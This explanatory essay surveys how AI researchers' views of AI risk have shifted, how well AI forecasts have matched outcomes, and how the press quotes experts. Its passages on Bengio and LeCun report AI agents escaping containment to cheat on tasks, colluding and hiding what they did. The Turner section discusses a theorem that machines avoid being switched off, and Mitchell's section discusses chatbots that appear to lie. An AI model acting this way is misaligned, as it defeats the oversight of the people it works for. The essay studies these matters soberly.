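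By Hinton's estimate, a sentence carries about 100 bits of information. If a network has a trillion weights and stores each in 16 bits, two copies can exchange

1,000,000,000,000 × 16 = 16 trillion bits,

or 160 billion sentences' worth, every time they share their weights. The comparison flatters the machine, since most of those bits merely repeat what both copies already know. But it does explain how one model could know more than any person has time to read.

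He also noticed that the largest models of the time could produce far more facts than a person could, even though they had about a trillion connections and a brain has roughly 100 trillion. He suggested that they might have a better way of learning. This argument is less convincing, because the models were trained on vastly more text than any human being could read. Yann LeCun takes their need for so much data as evidence that they learn badly.

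Neither argument shows that a well-informed machine would hurt anybody. To make that case, Hinton relies on subgoals, as Stuart Russell did with his coffee robot. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports an example Hinton gave The Atlantic on 24 September 2026, in which people ask an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might decide to get rid of the people, while a really smart one would realise that they wanted less carbon dioxide in order to live better. Hinton thus accepts that greater intelligence would prevent some misunderstandings, but he still worries that an AI could understand what people want without caring about it. Present systems, he said, mainly care about achieving whatever goal they get, and taking control away from people is often "the way to get stuff done".

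His best-known estimate has hardly changed. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that AI had a 10–20% chance of wiping out humanity within 30 years, and *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same range for "the coming decades". But his deadlines for action became much shorter. In September 2026 he told reporters at the US Capitol that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures, and in October he told The Guardian that people had "a couple of years to adapt". These statements are consistent, because his estimate for the next 30 years can stay the same even if he comes to expect the catastrophe earlier in that period.

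Hinton defended the figure to The Guardian by saying nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison implies avoiding AI altogether, since a passenger loses very little by not boarding, but Hinton does not go that far. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of another interview, reports that a week earlier he had said AI could not really be stopped, and that people should not refuse to use it because of the risk, given its value to science, medicine and education. He wanted companies to prove that a frontier model was safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with a new medicine. He described regulation to The Atlantic as a steering wheel, not brakes.

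At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton returned to the mother and baby he had mentioned ten years earlier and suggested building something like maternal instincts into AI. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years: designers should hardwire AI systems to pursue only the goals people give them, within guardrails such as empathy and submission to humans. The two men were closer on what to build than their public quarrel suggests, though Hinton doesn't think anybody yet knows how to build it.

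By November 2026 Hinton sounded gloomier about AI. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reports that he thought humanity might turn out to have been better off without it, and that he expected a large incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. He told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind, but that people could still do a lot to prevent it. Kennedy places him in what she calls the "slow it down, fast" camp, which fits his remarks about Anthropic's race with China better than his remarks about steering wheels.

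### Bengio

Yoshua Bengio changed his mind about how soon advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. In January 2015 he told Popular Science that journalists and some scientists were spreading a fear of AI "completely out of proportion with reality". He said researchers would be baffled if they built a machine as intelligent as a mouse in the near future. By 2019, when he mediated LeCun's argument with Russell, he thought the danger was worth discussing but expected researchers to solve the problem.

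Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. That July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading scientists had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within two decades, possibly within a few years.

Bengio has been unusually frank about the delay. In an essay on his website in August 2023, and in later interviews, he said that he had known the arguments for years, including those in Russell's 2019 book, but had ignored them. He explained that he had wanted to feel good about his research, and that it is painful for a scientist to consider that a life's work might be harmful. He said he overcame this largely out of love for his young grandson, whose future he could no longer take for granted.

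His confession gives other researchers a reason to examine their own motives, but it doesn't show that his new view is correct. The desire for comfort could also bias him towards the new view. He has publicly renounced his old position and founded an organisation on the new one, so it would be painful to discover that he had been right the first time.

In 2025 Bengio started LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build what he calls a "Scientist AI", a system that estimates what is true and has no goals of its own. Such a system could estimate the probability that an ordinary AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that he had become much more optimistic over the previous year, because he now felt confident that people could build AI without hidden goals.

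After the summer's incidents, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post of 11 September 2026, that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified". Four days later, in the interview reported in BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), he called the destruction of humanity "one extreme" and said that even shutting down a banking system would be "very, very serious". The next day Canada and Germany awarded LawZero $300 million. The title of a CBS News piece from 24 November, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, suggests that he was no less worried by then.

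Bengio's hope in January about what researchers could build is compatible with his alarm in September about what companies had built. His hope would be easier to share if LawZero had shown that its design works on systems as capable as the agents it is meant to restrain, and that companies would accept the delay.

### Hofstadter and his former student

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and developed programs that make analogies, had doubted for decades that machines would think any time soon. In June 2022 he described in The Economist how he and a colleague had tested GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, with absurd questions. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 did not understand what it was saying and was unaware that it did not.

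A year later, in a podcast interview published in June 2023, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that humanity was about to be "left in the dust". He had expected machines to need perhaps hundreds of years to rival people. He now thought it conceivable, though not certain, that machines would destroy humanity. Even if they didn't, he expected people to become as insignificant beside them as cockroaches are beside people.

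Hofstadter gave a technical reason for his surprise. He had long believed that thought depends on loops, in which a mind perceives and acts on itself. In models like GPT-4, signals pass through the layers in one direction, and he had not expected such a network to produce anything so intelligent. (There is a loop of a kind through the text, since each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next.) His surprise is a good reason for him to doubt his theory of the mind, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, because the theory was never about that.

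Hofstadter had also been afraid before. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and his former doctoral student, opens her 2019 book on AI with a 2014 meeting at Google where he told the engineers that he was terrified. He feared that a few simple tricks would be enough to imitate Chopin, and that human creativity would turn out to be shallower than he had believed. In 2023 he was still distressed about the loss of human dignity, but he now thought it was close.

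The same technology has changed Mitchell's views much less. In October 2019 she argued in *The New York Times* that people should not fear superintelligent AI, because a machine could not have unlimited intelligence while lacking common sense about its goals. In June 2023 she and LeCun debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI research posed an existential threat. Before the debate 67% of the audience agreed that it did, and afterwards 64% did. In *Science* in July 2025, she argued that chatbots appear to lie, without any intention to deceive, because they play roles learned from human writing and because their training rewards pleasing answers. She still thought the behaviour could do harm.

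Some of the danger remains under that explanation, because an agent that breaks into a company while playing a hacker has still broken into it. But the explanation matters for predicting how the agent will behave in later conversations, since an intention would carry over to them and a role might not.

### LeCun, Ng and Brooks

Forlini (2026) points out in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three deep-learning Turing laureates who isn't deeply worried. He told her he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, though the "zero concerns" in the headline referred to the recent incidents with rogue agents. He has changed his emphasis on timing. In October 2024 he wrote on X that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and that he and Sam Altman did not disagree about this. He can accept an early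 date because he expects designers to give the machines safe objectives.

LeCun and Hinton drew opposite lessons from the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the incidents were "totally preventable", because the agents had got out of leaky, badly designed containers. Hinton stressed that the agents had worked out how to collaborate and had conspired to hide what they did. Both agree that the agents were pursuing a task people had given them, but LeCun blames careless engineers, while Hinton has worried all along about machines that pursue their tasks too well. Better containers would help whichever of them is right. But Ma reports that OpenAI disclosed further hacks in September, some of which took place after it had added safeguards, so preventing them was at least harder than LeCun made it sound.

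LeCun made his case again in Seoul on 12 October. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's AI only reproduces the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He added that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no superhuman machine can suddenly appear. The exception is large because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software, and Paul Christiano's argument for a fast takeoff requires machines to be good at AI research rather than physical work. LeCun's best reply is that an AI with a poor grasp of the physical world would remain limited, however fast it improved its own code.

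Andrew Ng's views have changed the least. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 Ng described the warnings as "much more science fiction than science" and accused the industry of spreading them for publicity and to shape regulation. He had made the same accusation to a US Senate forum in December 2023, where he also put the chance of AI causing human extinction over a century at about one in 10 million.

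Ng's number is at least a million times lower than Hinton's. Among eight billion people, it means an expected loss of 800 lives in a century, compared with 800 million for a 10% risk. Justifying so small a figure would take remarkable knowledge of the next hundred years, and Ng has no more precedents to base an estimate on than Hinton does. His charge about publicity also fits some speakers better than others. Hinton had left Google before he gave his warnings, and Bengio works at a university and a non-profit.

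Rodney Brooks wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". In September 2025 he published an essay warning that walking humanoid robots could fall on people. These robots stay upright by pumping energy into their limbs, and a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, so a stumble becomes much more violent as the machines get bigger. He advised people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size one. The essay concerned machines that investors were already buying, and it did not revisit his earlier estimate about malevolent AI.

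Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded an AI company, is hard to place on either side. He signed the pause letter in 2023. In September 2026 he wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that extinction by 2030 was a fantasy and that constant attention to it had made AI's real harms worse. But he defended Jacob Coxon against personal attacks and considered him a useful witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed.

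### Turner's retreat from his own theorem

Researchers who became less worried are harder to find, but Alex Turner was one, at least for a time. In 2021 he and several colleagues published a mathematical version of the argument that machines will seek power. In a simple example, a machine can either be off, which is one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes gets a random reward, the best one will require staying on three times out of four. A machine that perfectly maximises its reward would therefore avoid the off switch under most goals. If staying on gave it a thousand outcomes to choose from, it would avoid the off switch under nearly all goals.

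In March 2024, Turner, then at Google DeepMind, published the essay "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong", in which he turned against the way people had used such results, including his own. The theorem counts possible goals as if training picked one at random. Real training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, and Turner argued that this need not produce a machine that wants reward or plans to maximise it. He still worried about people deliberately turning models into agents and setting them to work on large projects.

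Companies have since done that. Turner's support for Coxon in September 2026 described his colleagues' fears, so we can't tell from it whether he had gone back to his old argument. His case and Bengio's also show that a description of a researcher as "less worried" should specify what the researcher is less worried about. Turner came to doubt one route to disaster and Bengio grew more confident in one remedy, but each kept warning about something else.

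### Earlier dates and greater dangers

Most of the famous changes of mind were at least partly about dates.

| Researcher | Statements compared | How soon | How dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 and 1998 | No new date | From necessary for survival to a probable cause of extinction |
| Hinton | 2015 and 2023 | From 2070 or later to 5–20 years | Already doubted that people could keep control |
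| Bengio | 2015 and 2023 | From far off to within 20 years | From exaggerated to possibly catastrophic |
| Hofstadter | 2022 and 2023 | From perhaps centuries to soon | Extinction conceivable, insignificance likely |
| LeCun | 2019 and 2024–26 | Perhaps within a decade | No change |

Christiano belongs with Hinton. Chivers (2026) notes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei in 2016. In April 2023, Christiano put the total chance of an AI takeover at 22%. In 2026, he put the chance of losing control within three years at 15%. If "takeover" and "losing control" mean about the same thing and his total is still 22%, roughly two-thirds of the risk now falls in those three years (15 ÷ 22 = 68%). He could therefore have given the later warning without believing that AI was any more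 dangerous than he had thought in 2023.

The distinction affects what could change these researchers' minds again. A long stall in AI progress ought to reassure Hinton for a while. It would not have reassured Good, who attributed the danger to competition between countries, and LeCun does not need reassurance.

### What the converts cannot show about the field

Two of the three researchers who won the Turing Award for deep learning came to fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, while the third, Yann LeCun, did not. Their views don't show how common this fear is among AI researchers, because the three were not chosen at random and the sample is so small that the share would have risen from two-thirds to 100% if LeCun had changed his mind.

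Katja Grace's surveys cover the months when Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter changed their minds. Like Hinton, respondents came to expect machines to surpass humans much sooner, but they did not give a higher chance of an extremely bad outcome. AI researchers as a group therefore do not seem to have come to share Bengio's increased concern about the danger.

The median answer in a survey can stay the same even when many researchers change their minds. If 500 researchers in a field of 20,000 become much more worried and another 500 become much less so, a survey may find no change at all. The press could still run a year of stories about the first 500, since a scientist who fears his own invention is more newsworthy than one who has become less worried. Counting both groups would require asking the same researchers the same questions several years apart.

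The researchers who changed their minds also reacted to much the same evidence. Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter all spoke out within about three months in 2023, after using the same few chatbots. If those chatbots made human-level intelligence seem closer than it was, all three could have made the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the conclusion separately.

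## How researchers' forecasts compare with what happened

Researchers who told the public not to worry about AI often argued that the danger was far in the future. Andrew Ng said in 2015 that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and most of the AAAI Fellows whom Oren Etzioni polled in 2016 put superintelligence more than 25 years away. It is too early to check those forecasts. But AI researchers have been predicting other achievements since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed. The famous early forecasts greatly overestimated progress, while most forecasts from the early 2020s underestimated it.

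### Simon, Minsky and the early overestimates

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the talk. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 companies were paying for expert systems, but each could handle only one narrow speciality.

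Marvin Minsky wrote in a 1967 textbook that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. A generation later, the field was in its second AI winter. In 1970, Life magazine attributed to him a forecast that machines would reach average human intelligence by 1978, but he later disowned it.

The researchers who answered Donald Michie's 1972 poll did better than Simon. About a third of them expected a machine with an adult's intelligence within 20 years, and they were plainly wrong by 1992. Another third said 50 years, a period that ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT could write a decent letter but could not do most jobs, so this group was probably too early as well, though by much less than Simon was.

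In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined how far to trust predicted dates for human-level AI. They found that the dates were scattered over many decades and had not converged over time, and that experts' dates looked no different from non-experts'. This is not very surprising, because people learn to judge well when they find out about their mistakes quickly, and someone who predicts human-level AI in thirty years does not.

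Armstrong and colleagues also looked closely at five well-known predictions. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, in which scientists hoped that about ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Another was the criticism of AI by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought the field's methods would fail. Dreyfus was largely right and the Dartmouth scientists were wildly wrong, even though it was reasonable at the time to consider them more reliable, since they knew the subject and he was an outsider. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that every kind of AI prediction needs a wider margin of error.

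### ESPAI's milestones

Forecasts about small, definite tasks are easier to check. In 2016, Katja Grace's team asked researchers when AI would be able to do 32 such tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and it repeated the questions in 2022 and 2023. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the first two sets of answers with what AI had done by mid-2023. The years below are when the median respondent expected AI to have an even chance of managing each task.

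| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | First done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a person | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 |
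| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by mid-2023 |

The 2016 group forecast well. Alexander counted six tasks that AI had managed earlier than the group expected and six that came later or were overdue. Levermore (2023), who scored the same forecasts separately, judged that the researchers had expected AI to reach about nine of the 32 milestones by February 2023, and that it had reached ten.

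Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times more distant, or closer by the same factor.

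That sounds better than it is. Ten of the 32 milestones is 31%, and a forecaster who knew only that total and gave every task a 31% chance would have scored

0.31 × 0.69 = 0.21,

the same as the researchers. They had a good idea of how many tasks AI would manage but much less idea of which ones. (Levermore rounded their probabilities down, which may have cost them a little.) By his account, AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

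The 2022 group's forecasts look much worse. Alexander counted nine tasks that AI managed earlier than the group predicted and none that it managed later. No task could have been late by mid-2023, because all the forecast dates were 2024 or later. But AI could already do some of the tasks when the survey was taken. Respondents predicted 2027 for a poker program that had existed since 2019. ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed, managed five more tasks that they had predicted were four to ten years away.

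Alexander suspected that many respondents were judging how far away a task felt instead of estimating a particular date. If a task that seems "hard but not impossible" always feels six years away, a person will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. Someone with a firm view of the date would give the same year both times unless there was news. Between the surveys, the forecast for the median task moved three years later, about halfway between no change and a six-year shift. Respondents were pushing back their forecasts for many tasks just before AI managed them.

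The 2023 survey came almost a year after ChatGPT's release, yet its respondents still forecast that AI would not be able to write simple Python programs until 2025. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, judges that AI could perhaps write them by 2023 and definitely could by 2024, while Alexander had put the date at 2021. Any comparison also has to allow for the wording, because Grace's team had asked when a task would be *feasible*, meaning that a leading lab could manage it within a year if it chose to. Nobody has beaten Angry Birds with AI, but that may only be because no leading lab cared enough to try.

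### Mathematics

The largest errors were in mathematics. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that researchers expected to wait about 34 years, until about 2050, for a machine as good as the best entrants in the Putnam, a notoriously hard competition for North American undergraduates. They expected one that could routinely prove new theorems worth publishing in a top journal to take about 43 years, until about 2059.

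In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best student had scored 90. This was about 25 years before the date by which respondents to the first survey had given even odds of success. Such a forecast allows for earlier success, so one early result can't refute it. But by Levermore's figures, the median respondent had given only a 10% chance of this happening by 2031, 15 years after the survey. The researchers had already corrected much of this error. On the wording that Alexander used, the forecast date for the Putnam had moved from 2051 in the first survey to 2027 in the second.

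By 2023 the expected wait for publishable theorems had fallen to 22 years. The team also added a harder task that year, in which an AI is given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and must solve one "without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues reported that respondents gave this an even chance within 27 years, or by 2050. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years sooner.

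Researchers thought writing a novel would be much easier for AI than proving an important theorem, perhaps because they ranked the tasks by how hard people find them. Many people can write a readable story, but very few can prove such a theorem. However, a computer can check a proof, so an AI can practise on millions of problems and learn each time whether it was right. It can't practise writing novels in the same way, because no computer can reliably judge whether a chapter works.

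### The 2022 forecasting tournament

ESPAI's respondents spent a few minutes on their answers, so people who thought harder might have done better. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts, who debated one another and had incentives to be accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the first 38 questions, including four about AI progress.

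| What AI achieved | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts, who knew more about AI than the superforecasters, were less surprised by these results, but they had still thought each one unlikely to happen so soon. That same summer, ESPAI's respondents gave AI an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by 2027, which now looks like the better forecast.

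The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't gloomy about technology in general. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

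Some experts have continued to underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a later panel, in which the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of the problems from one calendar quarter, though later problems may be harder.

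AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviewed an earlier set of public predictions about 2025. The combined forecast was about right on AI's test scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted developments in 2025 about as well as people who expected such machines later.

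### Why nobody can mark an extinction estimate

In the tournament, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. The experts had done better on the AI questions, so their 3% may deserve more trust, although people who were right about mathematics are not necessarily right about extinction.

But those four questions were about how fast AI would improve, so people who expected rapid progress would have scored equally well whether they feared it or thought it harmless. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on all the scored questions and their beliefs about the long-term risks.

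Waiting for the answer won't help much either. Suppose that one researcher puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5%, another puts it at 0.1%, and humanity survives. Their Brier scores are

0.05² = 0.0025 and 0.001² = 0.000001.

The second researcher scores much better, but both thought survival was very likely. The first gave it a 95% chance and the second 99.9%, so survival is only 0.999 ÷ 0.95 = 1.05 times as likely if the second was right. Survival should therefore hardly sway anyone undecided between them. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Survival is also a single outcome, so forecasts of it can't be averaged the way Levermore averaged over 32 milestones.

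The record of milestones can test predictions of when powerful machines will exist, but not of what they will do. It weakens any confidence that rested on a distant date. Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars works only if the machines are very far away, and in 2016 his colleagues were wrong by 25 years about when AI would gain at least one ability. The record doesn't affect Yann LeCun's argument that designers can give machines safe goals, because that argument never depended on the date. The early record is also a reason to be cautious about short deadlines, such as the end of the decade in Jacob Coxon's warning, because Simon and Minsky were just as close to the work and their predictions were far too early.

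Researchers can make their warnings easier to check by predicting smaller events that would happen sooner, as Geoffrey Hinton did when he forecast a large AI incident by the end of 2027. Anyone will then be able to see whether he was right, although an incident such as a blackout lasting a few days would be weak evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

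## Who gets quoted, and what interests speakers have

Most people know what AI researchers think only through the few whom journalists quote. Scholars have measured who those few are and how often the news presents AI as dangerous. Critics accuse speakers of exaggerating or playing down the danger out of self-interest, but this is mostly unproven, since nobody can measure a motive directly. Critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Experimenters have tested this on members of the public, but not on governments or donors.

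### How the news has covered AI

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz collected more than 8,000 paragraphs about AI or robots that The New York Times had published since 1986. (Horvitz had chaired the AAAI panel on the future of AI.) Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI and ticked the hopes and fears they found in it. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s.

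Such mentions were rare. The workers found 231 in thirty years, including paragraphs in which only one of the three saw the fear. When Fast and Horvitz checked the same rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs were false alarms. For 1956 to 1986 they had only article summaries, of which 40 mentioned AI, the first in 1977. The newspaper's readers probably saw little of Norbert Wiener's or I. J. Good's arguments, though an article could discuss thinking machines without using the term AI.

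The tone of news coverage of AI changed after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared 5,846 articles about AI from 18 popular English-language news sites in the six months before and after the release. The sites together published 132 articles a month before it and 842 a month after. The share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and words such as "warn" became three times as common relative to other language about AI.

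Part of that rise may have come from the articles mentioning AI more often, which gave each one more chances to include an alarming sentence. That can't explain all of it, because language about danger also made up a larger share of the text. Much of the change came from mentions of fraud and cheating and from vague references to "AI risks". The second six months also included the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, so journalists wrote "warn" more often partly because more scientists were warning.

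Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared English-language news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East between 2022 and 2024. They had two language models state the moral of each article, and found that North American articles about AI urged caution more often than those elsewhere. But North American news was more negative in general. About 33% of its AI articles were negative, compared with 41% of its other articles. In the other regions, 13–15% of AI articles were negative.

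When Piper and Pearman controlled for how negative each article was, the regional gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. That adjustment may go too far, since an article can be negative because it warns about AI. The comparison with other news is more convincing, and it shows that the North American press was not singling AI out for negative coverage.

### Whom journalists quote

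For the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, J. Scott Brennen and three colleagues at Oxford listed the 150 most-cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States, then counted how often 114 news outlets mentioned each person between 1980 and September 2019. The top ten received 77% of the mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, and more than half the scholars in each country received none.

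Working with a company predicted news coverage, but being cited by other scientists did not. The 49 scholars with industry ties were 16% of the list but got 65% of the mentions. Companies' large press offices may explain this, but companies also hire people who are already famous. Journalists told Brennen's team that, because of deadlines, they go back to reliable talkers. One said that after finding a good speaker "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long".

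Such concentration can badly misrepresent opinion even if every quotation is accurate. Suppose that six of the ten most-quoted American scholars are worried about AI, but only 28 of the other 140 are. The worried make up 34 of 150 scholars, or 23%. If the top ten get 70% of the mentions and each group's mentions are spread evenly, the worried get

(0.70 × 60%) + (0.30 × 20%) = 48%.

If the famous ten were unusually calm, the news would understate the field's worry. Brennen's team counted names, not opinions, so their figures show that the press could mislead readers about what researchers think, but not whether it would overstate or understate their worry.

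Newer studies count everyone quoted, not just academics. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles from early 2024 worked in the technology industry. Barakat works for a firm that campaigns for more diverse sources. The sample also included a story about a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company X, and a reporter covering a lawsuit would naturally quote the parties.

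German newspapers were more balanced. *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,247 appearances by quoted speakers in ten newspapers from November 2022 to April 2024. Company representatives and scientists each accounted for about 30%. Musk and Sam Altman, the most quoted people, together accounted for only 5%. But among the speakers who offered some kind of expertise, only a fifth explained how the technology works, while twice as many spoke from experience of building or using it.

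An academic title can also lead readers to mistake the writer of a warning for someone who builds AI. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) covers 74 opinion articles in the Swedish press, 31 of them by academics. Academics wrote many of the articles about long-term risk, but computer scientists wrote none of these, although computer science was the most common discipline among the authors.

### Warnings that might serve a company

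In October 2023 Andrew Ng accused the biggest technology companies of promoting the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" to bring about strict regulation. According to Business Insider, he thought they wanted to shut down competition. A safety test that costs millions is a small expense for Google but could force a start-up, or a group of volunteers who give their models away, to close. In his newsletter, quoted by VentureBeat, Ng wrote that his greatest fear for AI's future was that "overhyped risks" would help lobbyists win such rules. Others, and later Ng himself, added that the warnings were good publicity because they made AI products sound powerful.

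The charge returned in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article EconoTimes republished from The Conversation, listed several ways the companies might benefit. A voluntary slowdown could put off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller and Chinese rivals. A pause could also give the companies time to make money from existing models, and an excuse if progress was levelling off. Models kept improving quickly that autumn, which counts against the last suggestion.

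Ng thought the companies were warning people to get strict rules, while the 2026 article suggested they were doing it to avoid such rules. Both could be right if the companies want rules they can afford to follow but their rivals can't. But if self-interest could explain either behaviour, other evidence is needed to show that it was the motive, such as internal emails or lobbying records, and the article offers none. The article shows that the companies could gain, which is a reason to check their proposals carefully, but it doesn't show that they were insincere.

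They also had something to lose. Kahn (2026) reported in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that President Trump had rejected a slowdown and attacked Anthropic. A company that wanted only publicity might have chosen a message that annoyed the government less.

The stronger reply comes from people who gave something up to speak. Hinton had left Google when he answered Ng's accusation on X in October 2023, and Jacob Coxon gave up unvested Anthropic shares.

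Some invented numbers show why the cost matters. Suppose that 60% of executives who fear AI would issue a public warning, but so would 50% of those who don't, because it is good for business. Starting from even odds, a warning raises the chance that an executive is sincere only to

0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.50) = 55%.

Now suppose that 10% of frightened employees would give up a fortune to warn people, but only 1% of the others would. The same calculation gives 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01) = 91%. This is the chance that an employee who gives up a fortune to warn people is really frightened. The employee could still be wrong, since many people have made sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

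Many university researchers have also had financial ties to large technology companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) gives figures for 135 computer science professors who worked on AI at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of these, 75 had at some point taken money from a large technology company or worked for one, 10 had not, and the ties of the other 50 were unknown. Such ties could make a professor more or less alarmed about AI, depending on whether companies profit from alarm or from calm.

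### Reassurance that might serve a company

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, sided with Ng and attacked people who called AI an extinction threat, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). Meta let anyone download its models for free, so it stood to lose from rules restricting powerful open models. In September 2026 the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies use to train their models, told a conference, "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

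Having an interest in the outcome doesn't make a speaker wrong. LeCun has given detailed arguments about machines' goals, and his work for Meta makes them no better or worse. But anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because Anthropic might profit from them should discount Nvidia's optimism for the same reason. Worried researchers outside the companies also have institutions to fund, as Yoshua Bengio does with LawZero.

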